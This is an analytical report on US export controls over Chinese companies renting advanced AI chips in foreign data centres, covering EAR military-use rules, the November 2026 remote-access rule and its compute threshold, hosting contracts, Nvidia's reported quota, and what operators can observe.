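Compute providers should keep their customers' certificates and require them by contract to follow the EAR. If a customer is a reseller, the provider can ask it to do the same with its own customers. The end user is usually the only company certain to know how it is using the chips, but it may not know how they reached the data centre. It breaches General Prohibition Ten only if it uses chips that it knows are connected with a violation. If a company has no staff or assets outside China, the US can do little in practice except blacklist it.

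### Military users

The EAR contain separate rules for military customers. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for certain listed items if the supplier knows they are intended for a military use in China or for a Chinese military end user. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and any organisation whose work is intended to support the development, production or upkeep of military items.

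BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers a narrower group of customers, the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, but applies to every item subject to the EAR. BIS reviews licence applications under both rules with a presumption of denial.

Both rules are much narrower outside China. A company in Malaysia counts as a Chinese military end user only if BIS has put it on its Military End-User List. For Chinese military intelligence abroad, the rule names a single organisation, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. Inside China, the lists are only examples, so suppliers have to judge for themselves whether unlisted organisations are covered.

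The rules also fit remote renting badly, because they apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. They clearly cover a supplier that knows at the time of sale that a military customer will use the chips. They less clearly cover a compute provider that takes on such a customer a year later. The May 2025 guidance treats a change of user or use as a transfer, even when a compute provider already has the chips. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's older position that providing computing power through a cloud is not subject to the EAR.

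American citizens and companies face a wider ban under General Prohibition Seven. They may not perform any contract or service that they know will support military intelligence in China, even if the equipment is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer at a Malaysian data centre could break this rule by maintaining Chinese-made servers for Chinese military intelligence, although a Malaysian colleague doing the same work would not.

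There is little public evidence of Chinese military use of chips in foreign data centres. BIS wrote that China uses advanced chips in military planning, autonomous systems and weapons design, and that Chinese operations seek such chips partly "by accessing datacenters". But it named no military organisation that had done so. The reporting on INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance does not identify any military project that used the rented chips.

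The US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises hosts to be aware of this list, but a listing does not by itself create a licence requirement under the EAR or show what Tencent runs on its rented chips. The defence-linked institutions that C4ADS identified had bought chips inside China. The lack of known cases of military use abroad is only weak evidence that there are none. A military user would have more reason to hide than a robotics firm, and a civilian company could do military work through its ordinary account.

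### When the tenant's customer changes

Suppose the Dutch compute provider leases the Johor hall directly from the operator. When it buys the servers in early 2025, it gives the server builder a signed statement that a Korean carmaker will use them. The operator signs an attestation that also names the carmaker. A year later the carmaker leaves, and the Dutch company rents the cluster to the Tokyo reseller, whose customer is the Shenzhen robotics firm. The servers stay in place, and the electricity bill hardly changes.

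| Company | What it learns | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen firm | That it is using the cluster, but probably not how the servers reached Johor | Stop if it learns of a violation |
| Tokyo reseller | The Shenzhen firm's identity, and perhaps its purpose | Refuse if it knows of a violation, past or intended |
| Dutch company | That the carmaker has left and the reseller has replaced it; the Shenzhen firm's name only if it asks | Correct its earlier statement if the change is material, and find out who the reseller's customer is |
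| Operator | Nothing, unless the lease requires notice or its staff see an unfamiliar name | Correct its own attestation if it learns of a material change |
| Server builder and Nvidia | Nothing, unless someone tells them | Take the change into account before the next sale or repair, if they hear of it |

The duty to correct a statement comes from BIS's rules on misrepresentation, which treat statements made in connection with an export as "continuing in effect". Anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing of a material change as soon as they receive information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to it. Without its attestation, the operator could learn of the new customer and do nothing, provided nothing suggested a violation.

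The Dutch company might argue that the change was not material. In early 2026 it could usually rent to either customer without a licence, so the carmaker's departure did not affect whether the deal was legal. BIS could reply that it tells suppliers in its guidance to ask who the end user is because the answer affects their decision to sell. The company would find its argument much harder to make after November 19, 2026, when § 744.24, the remote-access rule that BIS (2026) announced that month, made the location of a customer's headquarters decisive for many deals. In either case, the company with the clearest duty to tell BIS also earns the new customer's fees.

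### What a hosting contract can do

An operator can use its contracts to secure rights that the EAR don't give it. Greenberg Traurig recommend that the lease or service agreement include a warranty that the tenant will comply with US law, an indemnity if it doesn't, and a right to terminate. The operator should also obtain certificates that customers will not use the service to develop advanced AI models, or AI for military or surveillance purposes. It should have the right to audit these claims and require customers to renew the certificates periodically. The contract should also allow changes to its terms if the law changes.

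Read literally, the certificate on advanced models would exclude much of the AI industry, so an operator would probably have to limit it to certain customers or regions. The firm recommends the certificates especially for regions with strong ties to China.

Adding a limit on subletting to the lease may not cover the company that uses the chips. If the Singaporean tenant in the original example sublets its hall to the Dutch company, an ordinary subletting clause covers the arrangement. But the clause doesn't apply if the Dutch company then rents its servers to a Chinese customer over the internet, because it hasn't sublet any space. To cover this, the lease would have to require notice or consent for new computing customers as well as new occupants.

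Confidentiality is a common obstacle. A compute provider may have promised not to reveal its customer's name, as Datasection says it has, and a new audit clause in its lease with the data centre operator doesn't release it from that promise. The parties could let an independent lawyer see the customer list and tell the operator only whether the list contains a restricted company. They would need to agree on this before the provider signed its customers, and a provider with several data centres to choose from might refuse.

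Termination can also be expensive. At an assumed rent of $120 per kilowatt a month, a three-megawatt hall earns:

3,000 kilowatts × $120 = $360,000 a month

With seven years left on the lease, the operator would give up about $30 million. Greenberg Traurig suggests making the remaining rent payable at once if the landlord terminates for a breach of US law. This helps only if the tenant can pay and the local courts will enforce the clause. At the same assumed rent, Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts would have cost about $98 million a year, but the company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. The shortage of data centre space may protect a landlord better than the contract does, because the landlord can relet the space quickly, as Bridge did after Megaspeed left.

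Resale weakens all of these clauses because the operator's contract binds only its tenant. The tenant has to impose the same terms on the compute provider, which has to impose them on the reseller, and each must be willing to enforce them against a paying customer. If one company leaves the terms out, the operator may have a claim against its tenant but no right to question the company that uses the chips.

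Contracts are also of little use when both parties want to hide the user. The Malaysian data centre that asked its Chinese customer to work through a local company could have left any audit clause in its contract unused. An honest operator may rely on a customer's signed warranty only until a red flag appears.

### Malaysia's permit

Companies can have duties under Malaysian law as well as US law. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for high-performance US chips leaving or crossing the country. The requirement rests on a catch-all provision in its Strategic Trade Act 2010, under which a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item that it knows or reasonably suspects will be misused.

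A company that installs chips in Johor and rents them to a Chinese customer doesn't need a permit for the renting, and neither does the data centre operator that houses the chips. But the rule appears to cover even ordinary shipments out of the country, such as returning a faulty server to Taiwan for repair. So when a tenant wants to remove AI servers, the operator can ask whether they are leaving Malaysia and, if so, ask to see the permit. The tenant could say that the servers are going to another Malaysian data centre, and the operator would have no easy way to check.

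### Nvidia's quota

Nvidia can impose conditions that no government requires, because cloud companies need its next generation of chips. On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times cited five people familiar with the matter in reporting that Nvidia had set a 51 percent quota for its cloud partners, capping their Chinese business at 49 percent (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The quota applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales and regional teams passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to the news agency AFP.

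Reports differ on what the 51 percent measures. Stan describes it as the share of services sold to non-Chinese companies, while Udinmwen (2026) refers to a share of revenue in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. In a later article, Stan writes that Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

The choice of measure can decide whether a provider complies. Imagine a provider that rents 4,500 new chips to Chinese customers at $4 an hour and 5,500 older chips to everyone else at $2. Chinese customers have 45 percent of the chips, so the provider passes a test based on GPUs. They also bring in 62 percent of the revenue:

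(4,500 × $4) ÷ (4,500 × $4 + 5,500 × $2) ≈ 62%

The provider fails on that measure. Because it has only verbal instructions, it may not know which calculation Nvidia will use, and its landlord or lender has no document to check.

The quota also depends on how the provider classifies its customers. If the Dutch company counts the Tokyo reseller as Japanese, it could rent its whole cluster to the Shenzhen firm and report no Chinese business. To catch this, Nvidia would have to ask about the reseller's customers too. The quota also gives a provider close to the limit a new reason to prefer customers that appear Japanese or Singaporean.

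Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips soon went further. After the US remote-access rule of November 19, they told cloud companies that they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms, according to two people cited by CNBC. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the CNBC report. ("Neoclouds" are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power.) A ban is easier to apply than a quota because nobody has to calculate a percentage, but a seller still has to find out who is behind a reseller.

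The sellers' condition is stricter than the US rule, which requires a licence only for significant volumes. The sellers may have decided that a little Chinese business was not worth the risk of misjudging what "significant" meant. Within a week of the rule, thousands of Nvidia B300s had gone on sale, and Asian data centres were trying to attract American buyers.

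## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced AI chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that Chinese companies will remotely use a large amount of computing power there. A data centre that takes on such customers later may also need a licence, even if its chips arrived lawfully. BIS made these changes in an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is collecting comments. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

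### The law before November

BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 had left cloud computing outside the export controls. The agency treated software similarly, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let people abroad use commercial software hosted on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

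Wiley thinks the new rule "materially narrows" this position without entirely overturning it. On that reading, logging in to a rented server is still not an export. BIS instead requires a licence when chips are moved or when a data centre changes what it uses them for.

BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed the headquarters rule of 2023, which already required Chinese companies to get a licence to own chips abroad. The guidance therefore did not extend licensing to new companies. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* calls the result a "snapback" to 2023. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, praised the guidance as "a critical step" in a letter quoted in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

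The guidance dealt with buyers, so it did not cover renting. An older version of § 744.23, where BIS first placed the headquarters rule, gives "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" outside China as its example of a restricted company. That description covers a Chinese cloud company with its own data centre in Johor, but not a Chinese company that rents from Aolani, the Singaporean cloud company that serves ByteDance.

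Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give regulators explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) lists new powers over remote access among proposals still pending in June, and the act was still a bill in mid-November. The Senate does not appear to have passed it since. Unless the Senate passes the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

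The Commerce Department acted first. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the text and that the rule could help answer criticism of the department. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This may matter because BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted. BIS has already published frequently asked questions about the rule, according to its home page.

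### How § 744.24 works

The new end-use control is § 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It covers the chips in category 3A090, the computers in category 4A090, products in other categories that contain either, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that suppliers also sell separately. The EAR usually exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a company can't escape the control by building a restricted chip into a foreign server.

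A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer these items within a country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre of the kind BIS wants to control. Knowledge has its usual broad meaning in the EAR, which includes awareness of a high probability. BIS also says that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any Chinese ownership or control. A supplier that never asks who will use its servers therefore has a weak case for claiming that it did not know.

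The control applies to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it will provide computing power to or for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A summary line in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting sales to data centres "in arms-embargoed nations". This could mislead readers about where the data centres are, because most of those affected are in countries such as Malaysia and Japan and serve customers from the embargoed countries.

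The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access", so adding a reseller doesn't by itself avoid the licence requirement. In the hypothetical Johor cluster, the Dutch compute provider contracts only with the reseller in Tokyo, but the reseller's customer, a Shenzhen robotics firm, still receives the computing power. A supplier that knows this needs a licence, while one that has good reason to believe the reseller's customers are all Japanese does not.

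The computing power must also be significant, which § 744.24 defines as a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, added up across the chips. The total can cover a single data centre or several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose the Dutch company buys its servers to serve a Korean carmaker and switches to serving the Shenzhen firm a year later. The server builder had no knowledge of a Chinese user when it shipped the machines, so it needed no licence under § 744.24. But the change of use now counts as an in-country transfer, and someone in Johor must obtain a licence before it happens, even if the company holding the servers took no part in the original purchase.

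Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", but it does not call the continued service a violation in the same passage. One possible reason is that an existing rental can continue without anything being moved or put to a new use, so there may be no export or transfer to license.

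The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for a shopper. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could greatly benefit ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. It could also be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

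BIS will review applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applies to military users, so it could approve a rental on conditions such as monitoring. The number of licences it will grant is unknown.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The full formula for a chip's TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. If a chip has different speeds for numbers of different lengths, its TPP is the highest value the formula gives. The formula ignores sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and lets Nvidia advertise speeds twice as high.

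With the H100's TPP of about 15,831, the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 chips

H100s usually come in servers of eight. A Chinese customer could use 94 such servers (752 chips) and stay below the threshold, but adding a 95th would exceed it. At ten kilowatts per server, the 94 servers would need a little less than one megawatt.

The chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks each perform about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving a TPP of 40,000:

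12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

300 chips ÷ 72 chips per rack ≈ 4.2 racks

(A "GB200" is strictly a module with two of these chips and a central processor, so 300 chips means 150 modules.) The limit allows at most four GB200 racks. The later GB300 racks reach the threshold at about 200 chips, or fewer than three racks, because their 4-bit speed gives each chip a TPP of 60,000. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation of chips will reduce the amount of equipment that a Chinese company can rent without a licence, although the total computing power will stay the same.

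The table applies the threshold to the Johor example and three reported deals, assuming the Chinese customer can use every chip. B200 chips in ordinary servers are slightly slower than those in GB200 racks.

| Cluster | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical cluster in Johor | 2,048 H100s | 15,831 | 32.4 million | 2.7 |
| Indosat's racks for INF Tech | 2,304 in GB200 racks | 40,000 | 92.2 million | 7.7 |
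| Datasection's first order for Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 36,000 | 180 million | 15 |
| Aolani's planned racks for ByteDance | 36,000 in Blackwell racks | 40,000 | 1.44 billion | 120 |

Each of these clusters is well over the limit, so small errors in the chip figures would make no difference.

If INF Tech was using most of its 32 racks in Jakarta when the rule appeared, Indosat must obtain a licence by February 17 to continue the service. Indosat could probably avoid needing a licence by cutting INF Tech back to four racks and renting the other 28 to companies that aren't Chinese. INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care, so the exemption for recommender systems is unlikely to help.

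ByteDance's position is less clear. Aolani had some GB200 racks running by July 2026, and any that already served ByteDance above the threshold fall under the 90-day provision. Racks that arrive later need a licence before delivery. But ByteDance wanted the cluster partly for research and partly to serve customers worldwide, and some of that work may be exempt because it involves recommender systems. The number of racks ByteDance may use could depend on whether Aolani can leave the exempt work out of its total, and on how it would prove which work was exempt.

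Datasection's cluster is in Japan, where buying the chips is much easier than in Malaysia. If press reports that Tencent uses the cluster are correct, that use still needs a licence, because § 744.24 applies in every foreign country.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores older licence requirements for many other countries.

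The country licence requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files the required reports. Oracle can therefore bring chips to Johor without a country licence, while a Malaysian bank that wants the same servers for its own use needs one. BIS describes the exclusion as applying only to the country requirement, so § 744.24 would still apply if Oracle rented more than 12 million TPP of those chips to ByteDance for training.

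The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. A compute provider in Johor that sells its servers to another tenant in the same data centre needs a licence, unless the buyer qualifies as American. This helps explain why Asian data centres looked for American buyers and customers in the week after the rule.

Aolani's plans show how the two requirements differ. In September 2026 it announced 22,000 more chips for Malaysia and the Philippines. As a Singaporean company, it needs a licence for every chip that goes to Malaysia, even if only a local university will use it. The Philippines is not one of the five countries, so the main question for chips going there would be whether Chinese companies will use them.

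The United States has treated some other countries far more generously. In July 2026, BIS announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive advanced chips there without a licence. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The two governments also had an agreement on AI investment. A country's access to chips evidently depends on its relations with Washington as well as on the risk of smuggling.

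### Landlords that own no chips

BIS wrote the rule largely in terms of "data centers", and in colocation that term can mean the operator, its tenant or the compute provider. It is debatable whether an operator that owns no chips "provides" computing power.

BIS names the possible applicants for a licence after a change of use as "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". The final words suggest that the duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, though a cautious landlord could read the phrase as including any operator. When the Dutch company replaces its Korean customer with a Chinese one, the landlord transfers nothing and may not know about the change. The narrower reading also fits the rest of the EAR better, because a company usually needs a licence for its own transactions, not its tenant's.

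Whether the requirement applies to an operator probably depends on what the operator does. The owner of a powered shell supplies a building and an electricity connection, and has a strong case that it falls outside the requirement. An operator that also manages the servers, sells the computing power or shares the revenue is much more like a compute provider. Operators that sell both colocation and cloud services will have to look at each contract separately.

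The rule could affect even a landlord that needs no licence. If the landlord knows that a tenant is breaking the rule, continuing to host the servers could breach General Prohibition Ten, which bans servicing items connected with a known violation. BIS also threatens "future export restrictions" against any "data center" that continues an existing service without a licence. These could affect the whole building, because suppliers might then refuse to deliver chips to anyone at that address. An American tenant on another floor could be unable to expand as a result.

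### Adding up several tenants

The threshold raises a similar problem in a shared building. Suppose three unrelated tenants each rent 300 H100s to a different Chinese start-up. Each tenant provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they provide 14.2 million.

The total is over the limit if "a single data center" means the building, but no tenant is over it if the phrase means each tenant's own installation. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning, but it would be hard to apply. None of the tenants knows what the other two rent out, and a supplier delivering servers to one of them could hardly have knowledge of the total. Only the landlord deals with all three, and it usually doesn't know who their customers are.

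It is also unclear whether computing power for different Chinese customers should be added together. BIS refers in one sentence to a significant volume for "an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country, and elsewhere to significant volumes for "companies". A cloud provider could rent 700 H100s to each of 20 Chinese start-ups without a licence if each customer counts separately, but to only one of them if they count together.

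Large operators have the opposite problem, because the rule can combine sites that are far apart. For example, a compute provider might rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta, with each site providing 7.9 million TPP. If the provider runs the sites as one system that moves work and copies data between them, they are linked and the rule counts them together, at 15.8 million TPP. Otherwise, it counts them separately, and both are below the limit.

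A colocation company's own network should not be enough to link its tenants' servers. Many colocation companies connect their buildings with fibre so that tenants can exchange traffic, but they don't balance the tenants' workloads or replicate their data. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might combine them, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It regards the threshold and the method of combining sites as key issues for the industry to comment on.

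### What remains outside

The largest gap is in the United States itself. A chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so § 744.24 does not require a license for it. The Center for Technology and Statecraft projects ByteDance's US rentals at 60,000 Blackwell chips. At 40,000 TPP each, those chips total 200 times the threshold that applies abroad. The Remote Access Security Act might cover these rentals, since it concerns access to the technology as well as the shipment of chips.

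The rule may therefore push some Chinese demand towards American data centres, unless their owners turn it away for other reasons. US officials might accept this, because American agencies can investigate a cloud company in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor.

Small sites are another gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres and have 7,000 chips, with no site above the limit. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models or for many smaller experiments. It would take ten contracts and perhaps ten providers, which would make it more expensive and give more people a chance to notice a pattern.

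Under § 744.24, the Kuala Lumpur company behind the hard-drive flights would still count as Chinese if the Chinese developer were its ultimate parent. Hiding the ownership would change only what other companies knew. The Malaysian data centre would clearly have knowledge of the Chinese ownership, since it had proposed the new company, but a server builder that had seen only the Malaysian registration might not.

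Some companies may also lawfully move outside the headquarters test. A start-up with Chinese founders could move its head office to Singapore and sell most of its shares to foreign investors. If it has no Chinese parent and really runs its business from Singapore, the test no longer seems to cover it, even if its engineers remain in Shenzhen. BIS tells companies to look for Chinese ownership or control of any kind, but a Chinese minority shareholder does not by itself create a licence requirement under this section.

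### The policy argument

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". Developers care more about using chips than owning them, so they could easily get around a restriction on purchases alone by using chips remotely. If remote access is China's largest source of AI computing power, as ChinaTalk estimates, controls that didn't cover it could have caused little more than a modest delay.

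The rule's stated purpose is to keep advanced models from supporting Chinese military and intelligence work. BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms among the dangers. There is little public evidence that the Chinese military has used rented chips abroad, and the headquarters test covers robotics start-ups as well as defence contractors. Supporters can reply that a capable general-purpose model has military uses whoever trains it, and that a supplier can check where a customer is headquartered more easily than what the customer intends to do.

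Nvidia had already defended the rentals, saying the export rules allowed them by design. Jensen Huang has argued since 2025 that chip controls encourage Chinese companies to develop their own products and deprive American firms of a large market. Nvidia's quota for its cloud partners was a milder response to the same pressure than § 744.24, which requires a licence for any cluster of more than a few racks.

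Huang's argument is stronger for chips that Chinese companies can replace with domestic ones. Chinese-made accelerators already provide a large part of the country's computing power, and a customer that loses its servers in Johor has a reason to buy more of them. But Chinese companies were renting abroad partly because domestic chips were scarce or worse than the ones they could rent. Losing that access would probably leave many of these companies with less computing power in the short run, though it could help Chinese chip makers in the long run, as Huang fears.

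The host countries would bear much of the economic harm. Malaysia stands to lose projects that depended on Chinese customers, and its own companies now need American permission to import advanced chips, while American cloud companies operating in Malaysia do not. A government that wants local firms such as Indosat to compete with Oracle or Microsoft has good reason to object. But BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status under the export controls, so a host government that resists openly is taking a risk.

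There is also a security argument for allowing the rentals. A rented chip stays outside China, and the provider can see the customer's account. If the customer turns out to work for the military, the provider can end its access the same day, which nobody can do with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. If the rule drives customers to smugglers, the United States could lose both information about them and the ability to stop them. The 90-day deadline is an example of this control, since BIS could not set a similar deadline for chips already in China.

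The argument depends on the provider knowing its customer and being willing to act. In the case of the engineers with the hard drives, the data centre knew who the customer was and helped hide it from the auditors. Providers also tend not to inspect what their customers run. Cutting off access can't recover or disable a trained model once the customer has taken it away, as the engineers did on drives in their luggage.

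Case-by-case licensing could preserve some of these advantages. BIS could approve a cluster on condition that the provider identifies every user, keeps records of access and stops the service on request. It sets a similar condition for H200 buyers in China, who must carry out customer checks (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so a Chinese company now needs a case-by-case licence either to buy H200s for Shanghai or to rent more than about 758 of them in Johor. It would be odd if BIS approved the purchase more readily than the rental, because a foreign provider can disconnect only the rented chips.

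### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

The rule has also reopened the question of whether earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal, which many companies thought BIS had settled. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those deployments. In Wiley's view, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before the rule.

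BIS's own statements strongly support Wiley's position. A company that rented out chips in 2025 could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. It could add that BIS introduced § 744.24 as a "new" control, which would not have been needed if renting to Chinese companies had always required a licence.

The opposite argument is stronger when a provider bought chips specifically for a Chinese customer. The older headquarters rule applied to chips destined abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. An official could argue that Indosat's racks were "for" INF Tech, because Indosat bought them only after the server builder had found INF Tech as the customer. Lawyers who considered that deal legal evidently took "for" to mean only the company that receives the hardware. BIS's example of a Chinese cloud provider abroad supports their reading, since such a company would hold the chips itself.

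The evidence suggests that ordinary renting, where the provider bought the chips at its own risk and served several customers, was lawful. This is less certain if the Chinese customer paid for the hardware and controlled it, and whether ByteDance did so with Aolani's racks is unresolved. The EAR's rules on military uses applied in either case.

The May guidance is relevant to a different group, data centres that hold chips bought by or for Chinese-headquartered companies without the required licence. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" operators to stop using, storing or servicing such chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes this as applying to data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. BIS let them keep operating but did not forgive the original shipment.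 It also referred companies to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, which would have little purpose if BIS had decided to ignore past violations.

No court appears to have decided whether remote renting before November 2026 could violate the 2023 requirement. The limitation period for export violations is five years, so the government would have until February 2030 to bring a case over a shipment from February 2025, when Aolani began renting H100s to ByteDance. Morgan Lewis reports that legislation pending in June would extend the period to ten years and raise the maximum civil penalty from twice to four times the value of a transaction. For a purchase the size of Indosat's, the maximum would rise from about $200 million to $400 million, though Congress might not be able to apply the higher penalty to earlier deals.

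## What a facility can observe and which checks would reveal a hidden user

Under the November rule, a supplier's need for a licence can depend on whether it knows that Chinese companies will use a data centre's chips. The building's operator is an obvious company to ask. It can tell how much electricity a hall uses and who enters, but usually can't tell who logs in to the servers, what they run or who pays the tenant.

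### What an operator sees

An operator meters power so that it can bill tenants for it. Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the cooling load gives a second, rougher measure of power use. The operator also keeps delivery records, door logs and maintenance tickets. It installs cross-connects, the cables that link a tenant's equipment to a network carrier or another tenant, and each order shows which carrier the tenant uses and how large the connection is.

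How much of this the operator sees depends on the service it sells. In a managed service, it also looks after the tenant's servers. The table shows the usual pattern.

| What there is to see | Bare hall | Cage in a shared room | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | One reading for the hall | A reading for each cabinet or circuit | Often a reading for each server |
| Deliveries | Pallets at the loading bay, if the operator runs it | Labelled boxes, which staff may receive and store | Every server that staff install |
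| Visitors | People entering the building; the tenant may control the hall door | People entering the building, room and cage | The same, though the tenant seldom needs to visit |
| Network | The carriers that serve the hall | Cross-connect orders, and traffic volume if the operator sells the internet connection | Traffic volume, and often the network addresses at the other end |
| Maintenance | Faults in power and cooling | Remote-hands tickets, sometimes with serial numbers | Faults in the servers, and how busy the chips are |
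| Logins and jobs | Nothing | Nothing | Administrators' accounts and sometimes users' accounts, but seldom the content of the work |
| Who pays the tenant | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the operator sells the computing power itself |

Some of these records can hint at who the user is. A delivery note may name an unfamiliar company, or a tenant may request badges for another firm's engineers or order a private line to Hong Kong. Each of these has ordinary explanations. A ticket written in Chinese or a visitor with a Chinese name is not evidence of Chinese use in Malaysia or Singapore, where millions of citizens speak Chinese.

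Traffic volume is of limited use for detecting a hidden user, because most training traffic stays inside the hall. The engineers who flew hard drives to Malaysia took home several hundred gigabytes of results, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry 500 gigabytes in under seven minutes. An operator that measures traffic would see a brief spike, but encryption would hide the contents of the transfer. The address at the other end may belong to a cloud company or a corporate network in a third country.

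### The power check

An operator's power readings are most useful for testing whether the chips a tenant claims to have are really running. Suppose a tenant has bought 10,000 H100s for one building, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling:

10,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 14 megawatts

If the meter shows 5 megawatts, most of the chips are idle or absent. That much power could run only about 3,600 of them at full load:

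5,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 3,570 chips

The assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a little low for the tropics. An eight-chip server that draws ten kilowatts uses 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which leaves only 0.15 kilowatts for cooling. If a quarter of the building's power went to cooling and other equipment, each chip would account for nearly 1.7 kilowatts and the expected reading would be almost 17 megawatts. A reading of 5 megawatts is too low under either assumption.

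A low power reading could mean that chips are idle or that they are missing. A server that is switched on but has no work may still draw a quarter to a third of its full power, so 10,000 almost entirely idle chips could produce the same reading as 3,600 busy ones. A low reading means little at a new site but is more suspicious a year after delivery. A reading of the full 14 megawatts doesn't prove that the H100s are there, because other servers use electricity too.

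The check also needs information from two companies. The supplier knows how many chips it sold, and the operator has the meter reading. Neither can make the comparison unless one shares its figure with the other.

Even a perfect match would not identify the user, because the chips draw about the same power for the same sort of work, whoever rents them. The daily pattern of use doesn't help much either, because a service that answers people's questions is busiest when they are awake, and Malaysia, Singapore and China share a time zone.

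### Ten methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten ways of checking where chips are, what they do and who has them. They chose methods that could be in place within about a year, and rated each for maturity, effectiveness and the access it requires. A "high" effectiveness rating means that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would struggle to evade the method. They based the ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

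The last column of the table applies each method to the case of a Chinese company secretly renting chips that stay in Malaysia. Most of the methods address a different problem.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access | Would it reveal the renter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Only if the papers name it |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive | Only by chance |
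| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive | No |
| Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive | If it is already the customer at the time of sale |
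| KYC compliance audits | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive | If the exporter missed or ignored it |
| Line-of-business checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Only if the declared business looks wrong |
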